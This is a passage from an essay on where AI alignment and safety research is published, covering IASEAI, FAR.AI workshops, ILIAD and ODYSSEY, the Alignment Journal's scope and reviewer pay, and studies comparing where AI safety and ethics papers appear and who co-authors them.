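| FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops | Talks and conversation | It publishes talks, not papers |
| ILIAD | Mathematical and conceptual work on alignment | No |
| Alignment Journal | Theory of alignment, with some experiments | Yes |

### Safety and ethics at one conference

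The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference on February 6 and 7, 2025, just before a government summit on AI in Paris. The conference met at the headquarters of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy. Attendance was free but by invitation only, according to Civic Tech Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. People applied with a statement of interest or an abstract for a talk or poster. The organisers wanted to bring together academics, companies, campaigners, journalists and officials, and few officials would see a poster at NeurIPS.

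The second conference ran from February 24 to 26, 2026, at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* reported that more than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended. Some participants came from outside conventional research. A panel on AI and social norms included speakers from a policy centre and from WITNESS, a human rights organisation, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*. Researchers from DFKI, a German AI research institute, helped run a workshop on collaboration between disciplines.

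This time the conference also published formal proceedings through AAAI Press, the publishing arm of the association behind the AAAI conference. The press allowed each paper ten pages of content and registered a permanent identifier for it, and authors had to sign a copyright agreement. The proceedings came out in July 2026, nearly five months after the meeting, and contain 58 items. With about 14 attendees per paper, most people must have come to listen and meet others rather than to present.

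IASEAI's proceedings cover an unusually wide range of topics. One paper, several of whose authors work on safety at Google DeepMind, tests whether advanced models can act stealthily and understand their own situation. Another proposes an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Others deal with legal protection under the EU's AI Act, AI companies' environmental policies, and predicting foot complications in diabetic patients after they leave hospital.

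The superintelligence proposal would have been hard to place at FAccT, whose 2019 plan excluded "purely hypothetical" problems, and the legal paper would have puzzled most NeurIPS reviewers. But a programme this broad needs reviewers from many disciplines, and IASEAI has to find them for only a few dozen papers. A list of accepted papers doesn't show how strict those reviewers were, so until the conference has a longer record, hiring committees will have to read its papers to judge them.

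### Talks without papers

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs Alignment Workshops where researchers give talks instead of publishing papers. One took place in San Diego on November 30 and December 1, 2025, just before NeurIPS opened in the same city. FAR.AI's page for the *San Diego Alignment Workshop* lists recorded talks, including those by Yonatan Belinkov on interpretability, Max Tegmark on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety, Divya Siddarth on democracy, and Stephen Casper on models that anyone can download.

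The workshops add to mainstream publishing without competing with it. Speakers can still submit their work to NeurIPS, just as speakers at Real World Crypto, the cryptographers' meeting, can still publish elsewhere. People already travelling to the main conference can add a day or two to their trip. Students get useful conversations and perhaps a job lead, but no publication.

### ILIAD's first proceedings took eight months

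ILIAD is a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. About 120 people attended the first one, at the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley, California, from August 28 to September 3, 2024. Participants could propose and lead their own sessions.

*Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) describes how some academics and some alignment researchers dismissed each other's work. These academics thought alignment researchers were sloppy, ignored earlier literature and kept reinventing known ideas. The alignment researchers thought academics were slow, too concerned with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. Much of the early alignment work had appeared on websites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where researchers post essays and comment on them. The ILIAD organisers saw truth in both complaints and hoped a publication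 could combine academic review with the speed of a website.

On their first attempt, the organisers took more than eight months after the conference to publish nine workshop papers. They had randomly assigned two papers to each person who submitted one, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard, and had other work that took priority. Their main worry had been that too few people would submit papers, but they received enough and were happy with the quality.

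The random assignment matters because NeurIPS is often criticized for matching reviewers to papers poorly. Even at a conference of 120 people with a shared interest, a specialist in one kind of mathematics may not be able to check another kind. A dedicated venue makes good matching easier only if somebody chooses reviewers to suit each paper.

The organisers changed the process for their second conference, ODYSSEY, held at Lighthaven from August 25 to 29, 2025. They planned to finish reviewing within two months, post submissions publicly and let anyone review them. They also planned to avoid papers that already had good venues elsewhere, which they said included almost all interpretability research. This was reasonable, since interpretability was the largest safety topic at the mainstream conferences.

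The proceedings remained non-archival, which made it safer for authors to try an unknown venue. They only had to avoid submitting a paper to two places at once.

### What ODYSSEY's organisers learned from paying reviewers

ODYSSEY's organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a short public account of the paper's contents, strengths and weaknesses. A reviewer could therefore earn from $200 to $500. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300 each, the cost was

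2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper

The initial reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond to authors after the conference. This suggested that it might be better to pay reviewers for the whole exchange instead of only the first report. The organisers could not tell whether the money or the conference deadline had made reviewers prompt, because they had no unpaid reviewers for comparison. When they described the trial, they had not yet sent the payments or asked participants about them.

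The reviewer abstracts caused very little conflict, although the organisers had expected authors and reviewers to fight over the wording. The abstracts they later reprinted are fairly candid. One is about a paper by John Dunbar and the well-known computer scientist Scott Aaronson on when large random neural networks behave like random functions. The anonymous reviewer called its main result a useful but fairly straightforward extension of known results.

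Two reviewers who signed their names also criticised the papers they reviewed. Daniel Herrmann warned that the theorems in a paper on decision theory relied on strong assumptions. Rif Saurous wrote that it was unclear how far to believe another paper's model of general intelligence. The organisers chose these examples to show the format at its best, so other abstracts may be blander, but these give readers information that acceptance alone would not.

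### Why the founders wanted a journal

The ILIAD organisers had said they might start an archival journal if the proceedings went well. The Alignment Journal is a sister project of ILIAD, and its managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. In their plans for its features and policies, the Alignment Journal's founders argued that each existing kind of venue fails alignment research in a different way:

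- **Traditional journals** cover many relevant disciplines, but their editors often don't know the alignment literature, and they are slow, expensive and conservative.
- **Machine learning conferences** publish some good alignment work, but favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding. Their reviewers are rushed and have little motivation.
- **Workshops** are expensive to attend and filter papers poorly, and their papers count for little in a career.
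- **Websites and preprints** are fast, but usually only the most popular work gets careful expert criticism.

Like the founders of ICLR, they offered examples and experience but no count of good papers that reviewers had rejected. The description of online forums is probably the easiest part to accept, because readers choose what to comment on and a long proof by an unknown author is unattractive.

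The founders conceded that conferences bring people together, that their deadlines make everyone work faster, and that their organisers can recruit authors as reviewers. But a yearly deadline is a bigger problem for a subject with only one suitable venue, because an author who misses it has to wait a year. Running an event would also take a lot of work that would not help with reviewing. And the founders wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, who would not be among a conference's authors. They did not rule out adding a conference later.

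Researchers in reinforcement learning have since made a similar choice. Their conference, RLC, had always published its papers in a journal but reviewed them all at once. In October 2026, the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) began accepting submissions all year. Its editors explained that assigning all the papers at once had matched reviewers by availability instead of expertise, and that changing the chairs every year had lost experience. Authors whose papers are accepted by a set date, probably around May, will present them at the next RLC.

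This supports the Alignment Journal's argument for continuous review, but it also shows that a field can adopt continuous review and keep its meeting. Alignment researchers arguably have a similar combination already, since the people who write for the journal can meet at ILIAD or the Alignment Workshops.

### What the journal accepts

The Alignment Journal covers how to design a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values. According to the scope it announced with its editorial board, a paper's main claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The claim could be a theorem, a proof that something is impossible, or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal also welcomes experiments that test such a claim, as well as rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems.

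Reviewers judge a paper on three criteria: its claims must be correct, with any serious caveats stated prominently; it must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems; and it should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Strict novelty is not always necessary, so a good synthesis of existing ideas can qualify. The founders also want more negative results, including refutations of published work and attempts at a formal theory that failed for a clear reason.

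Editors decline some papers without sending them to reviewers, which is known as a desk rejection. The common cases include:

- Interpretability papers that report what researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- Tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- Papers that present a benchmark or dataset
- New training methods that have no principled basis and are judged mainly by performance
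- Papers on attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- Position papers and research agendas without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- Surveys that list earlier work without a deep synthesis

This would exclude much of what the mainstream conferences publish as AI safety, so the journal is unlikely to draw away most safety papers. Its founders also don't expect to review governance, ethics or security engineering for now, so it will do little for safety researchers in those areas. A researcher who finds an alarming behaviour in one model might have trouble publishing it there, even if the finding is important, because it isn't yet part of a theory. The exception for rigorous studies of misalignment helps, but editors will have to decide how much theory such a study needs.

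One paper already under review shows what the founders are looking for. It is about when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even if none of the reviewers shares the user's values. Suppose a user values money and health equally, but one AI reviewer cares only about the user's money and the other only about the user's health. If both report honestly, and an action goes ahead only when each expects to gain from it, the user can expect to gain too. The paper gives the general condition that guarantees this, including for panels that tolerate a few objections, and its argument does not depend on any particular AI model.

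### How the journal pays and chooses reviewers

Under the plan, editors would pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. The founders published a possible starting schedule with a base payment of $100 plus $20 per page, not counting appendices. An excellent review doubles the base. Each week before a four-week deadline adds $100, and writing the reviewer abstract adds $300. For a 20-page paper, the schedule works out as follows:

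| | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base ($100 + 20 × $20) | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for quality | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

On a paper of this length, quality earns a reviewer much more than speed, but on any paper shorter than ten pages, speed earns more. The base for a five-page paper is $200, so an excellent review sent on the deadline earns $400, while a standard review sent after one week earns $500. The founders said they expected to adjust the payment schedule, and a speed bonus that grew with the length of the paper would fix this problem.

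They thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because they estimated that a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. The $3,000 average is about three and a half times what ODYSSEY spent. A small journal with donors can afford that, but paying the same for each of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would have cost about $65 million.

The founders listed several ways paying reviewers could backfire. People who would have reviewed out of goodwill may start to see reviewing as a poorly paid job. Editors might favour friends when they decide whose review was excellent, and outsiders may suspect that researchers are passing philanthropic money to one another. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment. The founders planned to let these reviewers direct the money to a charity, but admitted this is a much weaker incentive.

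Once a paper passes the editors' first check, the journal also posts its title and abstract on its website, where anyone qualified can offer to review it. Editors decide whom to accept, and they usually plan to invite no more than one reviewer suggested by the authors. People who want to read a paper are likely to read it carefully, but an author's friends or rivals may also volunteer, and in a small field, editors may have trouble finding anyone who is neither. The public listing also lets people work out which papers were rejected or withdrawn, which could deter authors from fields where rejection is normally private.

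Reviewers know who the authors are, because authors must post a preprint under their own names before submitting. The reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, but by default the journal publishes their names if it accepts the paper. If it rejects the paper, their names stay secret, though authors can publish the discussion. This secrecy protects junior reviewers from retaliation, but it also hides reviewers who unfairly block a rival's paper, a weakness the founders acknowledged.

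The reviewer abstract, now called a review summary, appears beside the authors' own abstract. Authors don't have to agree with it, but if they find something in it unacceptable and can't persuade the editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper. After months of review, an author has a strong reason to accept a critical summary. But reviewers also have some reason to soften one, since they may not want an accepted paper to be withdrawn.

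Unlike ICML, the Alignment Journal plans to let all reviewers use AI freely, as long as they disclose it. Its team's plan for adapting to AI gives priority to software that suggests reviewers, including people in other fields who don't know the authors or cite the same work. A bad suggestion does little harm because the editor can ignore it. The team may also offer reviewers an AI-generated critique, but only after they have submitted their own reports, so that it doesn't shape their first impression.

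### Open since October, with few reviewers so far

*The Alignment Journal* first invited selected authors to submit, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It did so on schedule, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on October 22. At about that time, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. The editors had found three of the nine reviewers they were looking for, and two of the papers had no reviewers yet.

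The early numbers suggest that money and a sign-up button don't remove the shortage of expert reviewers, though four papers are too few to judge the journal fairly, and the editors may have filled the remaining reviewer places within days. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which will require finding reviewers much faster.

The journal is archival, so publishing in it is also a risk for authors, and a student on the job market might reasonably prefer a conference that every committee recognises. But the editors will consider papers that have already appeared at a conference or workshop if the authors have added something substantial, such as new theoretical results, and not just proofs that the conference version left out. An author can therefore publish a short version at NeurIPS and a longer one in the journal, as theoretical computer scientists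 have long done.

### Will outsiders read it?

Alignment researchers had proposed their own journal before. One proposal, made in an online discussion, was to pay reviewers well, reject unsuitable papers within a week and return first reviews within two weeks. Its author argued that a journal limited to alignment could keep a pool of reviewers who knew the subject.

That pool is also the main worry. An alignment paper at NeurIPS might catch the attention of a machine learning researcher who came for something else, but few such researchers will browse a journal about aligning superintelligence. The journal's third criterion requires only that a paper be valuable to some alignment researchers, so authors may also stop explaining why their work matters to other fields, which Frickel and Gross would count as a loss.

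A paper that mainstream conferences such as NeurIPS would have rejected loses no readers there by appearing in the journal, and it gains a careful review. Papers that could have appeared in either venue could lose mainstream readers, but the journal's narrow scope keeps the number of such papers fairly small.

The first announcement gave critics some evidence of insularity. One reader thought it addressed LessWrong users instead of the wider research community, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact". The founders replied that they were trying to reach both groups and that this was how they talked, but said they would use more conventional language. Another reader asked why they had chosen the word "alignment", since much of the work they wanted aimed to make AI safe by other means, such as limiting what it tries to do.

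Philosophers had a different concern, which was whether the journal would take very speculative work. One reader raised it, arguing that most of the key questions are philosophical. A founder answered that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal. The founders later included moral philosophy and decision theory in the journal's scope but asked for precise arguments, so exploratory essays will probably stay on the forums.

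The founders have tried to avoid insularity through their choice of editors. The eight senior editors include Seth Lazar, a philosopher, Andrew Saxe, a theoretical neuroscientist, and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor of engineering. Another senior editor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was also a chair of AAAI's alignment track this year, so he can share ideas between the journal and a mainstream conference. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in number theory, is one of seven advisers. The full board decides on policy and hears appeals.

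However, several editors and advisers have worked on alignment for years. Senior editors Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, for example, were announced as speakers at the first ILIAD. This is normal for a new venue. The circle around the first S&P symposium was just as small. Editors from outside the field will make more difference if they handle many papers and recruit colleagues who have never written about alignment.

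The journal's sources of funding could also narrow its outlook. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has added some support, and NTT Research, a company laboratory, has contributed in kind. A reader asked about AI companies offering funding to make their own kind of research more prestigious. A founder replied that the risk of bias would probably outweigh the benefit, but that donations from individual employees might be acceptable.

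The founders have promised to publish the journal's turnaround times, its reviewers' workload and how satisfied its authors are. These figures will show whether the journal is run well, but not whether it has become insular. To help readers judge that, the founders could also report how many reviewers had never published on alignment before and how many papers citing the journal come from other fields.

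## AI safety and AI ethics compared: where papers appear and who writes together

Some readers worried that the Alignment Journal would serve only insiders, but they had little evidence beyond its wording. Two recent studies provide data on whole fields, comparing AI safety with AI ethics, the study of harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics researchers have had their own conferences since 2018, while safety researchers have mostly gone without. Both groups publish mainly at the same large conferences, but safety and ethics researchers write papers together less often than chance would predict. Neither study shows that separate venues are the reason.

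### Sorting 69,290 papers

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected main-conference papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Silva and Oduro call the first seven "mainstream", so their mainstream figures include more than the three big machine learning conferences.

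A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and general machine learning, as in the earlier count of safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It chose ethics or safety when in doubt, which left 8,374 candidates. A longer second pass scored how central ethics or safety was to each candidate and dropped papers that mentioned it only in passing, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

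To check the labels, Silva and Oduro ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on which papers to keep in the first pass. On whether the concern was central, they agreed 85 percent of the time, which is less impressive than it sounds. Most candidates pass this test, so the models would have agreed on about 72 percent of them by chance. They covered a little under half of the remaining distance:

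(85 − 72) / (100 − 72) ≈ 0.46

This figure, called Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and 0.46 is moderate. One author then judged 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the study's label in 96 of them. This check can't catch papers that both models mislabeled. The labels are reliable enough to show large trends, but a difference of a few dozen papers could easily come from labeling errors.

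### Safety grew where ethics already was

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent), growing fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Ethics papers also increased, from 318 to 1,213, but stayed between 5 and 7 percent of the total, and safety overtook ethics in 2025. An earlier count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, gives a similar safety share for 2025 (6.1 percent), but both teams used DeepSeek models, so the two counts could share mistakes.

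Mainstream conferences published 97.1 percent of the safety papers and 65.8 percent of the ethics papers. They also published 97.5 percent of all the papers in the collection, which includes no conference dedicated to safety. Safety papers are therefore distributed almost exactly as papers in general are, so these figures don't show that safety researchers avoid the ethics conferences. In 2025, 27 of the 459 papers at the ethics conferences (5.9 percent) were about safety, compared with 6.4 percent at the mainstream ones. Silva and Oduro write that safety research "barely enters" the ethics venues, which is true of the number of safety papers but not of their share.

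Ethics has an unusual distribution, accounting for about 85 percent of papers at the ethics conferences and 4 percent at the mainstream ones.

However, the share of ethics papers published at dedicated ethics conferences fell from 40 percent in 2020–22 to 32 percent in 2023–25. Part of this fall occurred because mainstream conferences grew faster, which reduced the ethics conferences' share of all papers from 2.7 to 2.4 percent. Still, the ethics conferences evidently did not draw this work away from the mainstream.

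Mainstream machine learning conferences and dedicated ethics conferences publish different kinds of ethics research. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, which has precise mathematical definitions. Papers at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability, which machine learning conferences rarely cover. As with safety, the mainstream conferences mostly publish the ethics work closest to ordinary machine learning, and the existence of dedicated conferences has not changed this.

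### Race-focused papers: shelter or confinement?

Silva and Oduro were particularly interested in research on racial harm. They called a paper race-focused if race was a central or substantial part of it, not just a column in a dataset. They found 254 such papers, and 55 percent of them appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 percent of the collection.

| Conferences | All papers | Race-focused papers | Race-focused per 1,000 papers |
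|---|---|---|---|
| General AI (4) | 52,977 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Language processing (3) | 14,605 | 85 | 5.8 |
| Ethics and society (3) | 1,708 | 139 | 81.4 |

FAccT, AIES and EAAMO provide reviewers who understand the subject, which may have helped this work get published. Some of the 139 papers might never have appeared if they had needed to satisfy reviewers at NeurIPS. But the separate conferences may also have isolated the work, because once a conference on fairness exists, a NeurIPS reviewer can tell authors to send their paper there, where most machine learning researchers will never come across it.

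Race-focused papers are about ten times as common at the language-processing conferences as at the general AI conferences, even though language researchers could send their papers to FAccT just as easily as anyone else. FAccT's existence therefore can't be the whole reason so few appear at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. The subject probably matters more, since researchers who study language will encounter dialects and stereotypes, while those who study optimisation may never have to think about people.

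This makes shelter the more plausible reading, but some confinement is still possible. Measuring it would require comparing how often mainstream reviewers reject papers on racial harm with how often they reject other ethics papers.

The number of race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. These papers stayed at 5 to 7 percent of ethics research throughout, so they grew roughly in line with ethics research as a whole and much more slowly than safety research.

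### Benchmarks and people

The fields also rely on different evidence. A paper can use several kinds, so the columns below do not add up to 100 percent.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
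| Systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers are about ten times as likely as safety researchers to study people, but only about one in ten ethics papers does so. Most ethics papers also use automated metrics. The contrast is sharper among the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, where 21 percent use data from participants and 19 percent look at deployed systems. If safety researchers rarely collect such evidence, they are unlikely to notice the harms it reveals.

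Mainstream reviewers, who like benchmarks, may have encouraged safety researchers to work this way. But they can't be the only cause, because safety researchers evidently do the same when they don't have to please a conference. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 1,780 safety papers, most of them from 35 laboratories and other organisations and from individual researchers, and included work that no conference had reviewed. They too found almost no participatory research, in which the people affected by a system help to study or design it.

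Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared these papers with 1,770 from FAccT and AIES and found several shared concerns, including unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what models do. The reasons often differ. For example, ethics researchers tend to want explanations so that people can hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

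They also used software to measure how similar in meaning the two sets of abstracts were. The similarity increased over the years, mainly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. The researchers caution that AI writing tools may simply be making all abstracts sound alike. Since they defined ethics as whatever FAccT and AIES publish, they can't distinguish traits of the field from traits of those conferences.

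### Who decides what counts as safety?

Any count of safety papers depends heavily on the definition. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of their papers with those in the co-authorship study described below, which used a broader definition of safety. Of the papers that the other team had classed as safety, Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27 percent as safety, 31 percent as reliability, 32 percent as general machine learning and 10 percent as ethics. The two teams agreed much more often about ethics, on 81 percent of the papers.

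An older study, *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), defined the field even more broadly, counting ethics, fairness and privacy as parts of it. Under that definition, AI ethics is not a separate field that can be compared with AI safety.

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because AI companies use a similar one in their safety frameworks. In these documents, companies commit to act if a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks, or if it might escape human control. Most set no such threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere cover it to some extent.

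Their argument draws on Sylvia Wynter, a theorist important in Black studies. Wynter held that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he were all of humanity, and defines him against Black people. Silva and Oduro argue that the scope of AI safety has a similar effect, because it determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. Before presenting their results, they set out three expectations and explained what would contradict each. They expected research on racial harm to be absent from the venues where safety grew, safety papers to rely on measurements of models, and authors to describe racial harm as bias even when a safety technique caused it.

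All three expectations held. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. This result is partly due to the model's instructions, which were to class social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and also recorded the vocabulary each abstract used, whatever its class. Only 3 of the 254 race-focused abstracts described the racial harm in safety terms.

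Their best examples are papers on tools used in AI safety. Researchers found that filters for toxic language and some alignment training worked against racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, and published these findings as ethics research. When a safety technique harms the people it is supposed to protect, that seems to be a safety problem too. This is a good objection to where the boundary between safety and ethics is drawn, and it doesn't depend on how a model sorted the papers.

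Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that the boundary depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is, but their numbers support this less strongly. Only 11 percent of safety papers mention harm to any person or social group, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Only 28 papers cover control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, the topics that deal most directly with catastrophe. Most safety papers describe what a model does without mentioning people at all, so the absence of Black communities may be part of this broader pattern. One could test this by counting how often safety papers name any other group.

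But whatever the motive, if governments and companies adopt safety researchers' tests as the standard way to judge AI, they may never test for harms that those researchers leave out.

Silva and Oduro do not hold up ethics as a model either. They cite *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022), which examined papers from FAccT and AIES. In 2018, 61 percent of the papers took no account of whether AI harms some groups more than others. By 2021 this had fallen to 29 percent, so the ethics conferences had the same fault in their early years and partly corrected it. The criticism of safety also comes partly from inside the field, since Silva did most of the work during a fellowship at Black in AI Safety and Ethics, which its founders describe as an AI safety organisation.

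### Measuring who writes with whom

Researchers can publish at the same conference without working together, so Roytburg and Miller (2025) looked at co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then built a network linking people who had written a paper together. They excluded anyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, or 22 percent.

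Their main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship links that join two people in the same group. Suppose four safety researchers and four ethics researchers have ten links between them. Five links join two safety researchers, four join two ethics researchers, and one crosses between the fields. Nine of the ten links are within a field, so homophily is 90 percent. Eight people can form 28 pairs, of which 12 are within a field, so choosing co-authors at random would give a homophily of about 43 percent. Homophily well above that level indicates that the two fields are separated.

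Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1 percent, compared with the roughly 51 percent that random pairing would produce given the number of links each field has. Researchers do tend to write with people from their own field, but the interpretation of this result depends on how the study counted people who work in both.

### Half the regular authors have worked on both

An author in this study counts as purely safety if all the keywords in their papers come from the safety list, and purely ethics if they all come from the ethics list. Everyone else counts as mixed. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 27 percent are purely safety, 22 percent purely ethics, and 51 percent mixed.

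Measured homophily depends on how we classify people who work on both subjects. Suppose a ninth person who does so joins the small network, having written with two people from each field, which brings the total to 14 links. Homophily stays at 90 percent if we leave the newcomer out, but it falls to 79 percent (11/14) if we count them as a safety researcher and to 64 percent (9/14) if we count them as belonging to neither field.

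Roytburg and Miller do not explain which method they used, but their other figures narrow it down. They report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. For every 100 links between the fields, this implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

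This matches their overall figure exactly, so everyone in the links they counted must belong to one of two groups. They must have put at least some mixed authors in one group or the other, perhaps according to which keywords were more common in those authors' papers. If they had left out all the mixed authors, homophily would be 100 percent. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never have written a paper together, since its keywords would have made at least one of them mixed.

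Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right if some of these people have worked on both. A fairer reading is that the division is milder, and researchers who lean towards one field mostly write with others who lean the same way.

The number of mixed authors may be too high, because one word can be enough to classify an author as mixed. The safety list includes "validation" and the ethics list includes "transparency", and researchers in either field might use both. Even so, the figure fits the argument in *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) that a simple split between ethics and safety does not accurately describe how people discuss AI.

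### Few go-betweens, or just a few busy people?

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile. They traced the shortest chains linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, in which each person has written a paper with the next, and found that 58.0 percent ran through the 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors, or about 46 people.

They also ran a comparison that makes this concentration less striking. They kept all the links but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, and the top 1 percent of authors still carried 52.9 percent of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing with a great many others, and only about five percentage points have to do with the two fields.

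Roytburg and Miller also removed the 50 best-connected people from the network. The share carried by the top 1 percent then fell to 13.2 percent, compared with 14.1 percent when the labels were shuffled. The similar results show that the whole network depends on its best-connected members and that the connection between safety and ethics is not unusually fragile.

Distance is somewhat better evidence of a gap. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled, a statistically significant but modest difference. Pairs of ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected than these cross-field pairs, at 15.0 percent, compared with 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers. So ethics researchers are thinly connected even to one another rather than closed off as a group, perhaps because people in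 law or philosophy often write alone or in small groups.

The 21.5 percent benchmark may also be too high, since it exceeds the average for pairs within a field (19.3 percent). The shuffling probably gave field labels to mixed authors, who are likely to have more papers and co-authors than specialists. By seven steps, the difference between same-field and different-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

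### Did separate conferences cause the gap?

Roytburg and Miller write that separate conferences, funders and departments keep AI safety and AI ethics divided. Their remedies include joint conference tracks, review panels drawn from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. In the version in IASEAI's proceedings, they point out that even IASEAI's call for papers put the two subjects in separate tracks.

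About two-thirds of ethics papers already appear at the mainstream conferences where safety researchers publish, yet the two groups write together less than chance would predict, so separate conferences seem unlikely to be the main cause of the divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share a venue but talk past each other. A joint track might help, but researchers who meet at NeurIPS every year without collaborating may need a better reason to do so than another shared programme. Requiring mixed teams would increase co-authorship between the groups, though some co-authors might be included only to satisfy the rule.

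Neither study can settle the question, because both collections begin in 2020, two years after FAccT and AIES first met. We can't tell whether ethics and safety researchers wrote together more often before those conferences began. Roytburg and Miller could get closer to an answer by checking, in the papers they already have, whether ethics researchers who publish at NeurIPS have more safety co-authors than those who publish only at FAccT. If they do, the reason might be that people who already wanted to work with machine learning researchers chose NeurIPS.

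The studies show even less about how isolated either field is from machine learning as a whole, the question that matters most to researchers deciding whether to found a conference. Silva and Oduro did not look at authors. Roytburg and Miller discarded almost 96,000 papers before drawing their network, so a safety researcher who also writes about computer vision with ten colleagues looks the same in it as one who never works with anyone outside safety.

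Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that people can read and use each other's work without writing together, and citations can show some of this. In the citation map that Laufer and colleagues made of FAccT's first four years, the groups of papers on fairness and on explaining models were similar in size, and both were mainly about machine learning. Researchers publishing at FAccT were clearly still reading machine learning work. Counting the citations to FAccT in ordinary machine learning papers would help show whether machine learning researchers were reading FAccT papers too, and the 96,000 papers that Roytburg and Miller discarded would be a good place to start.
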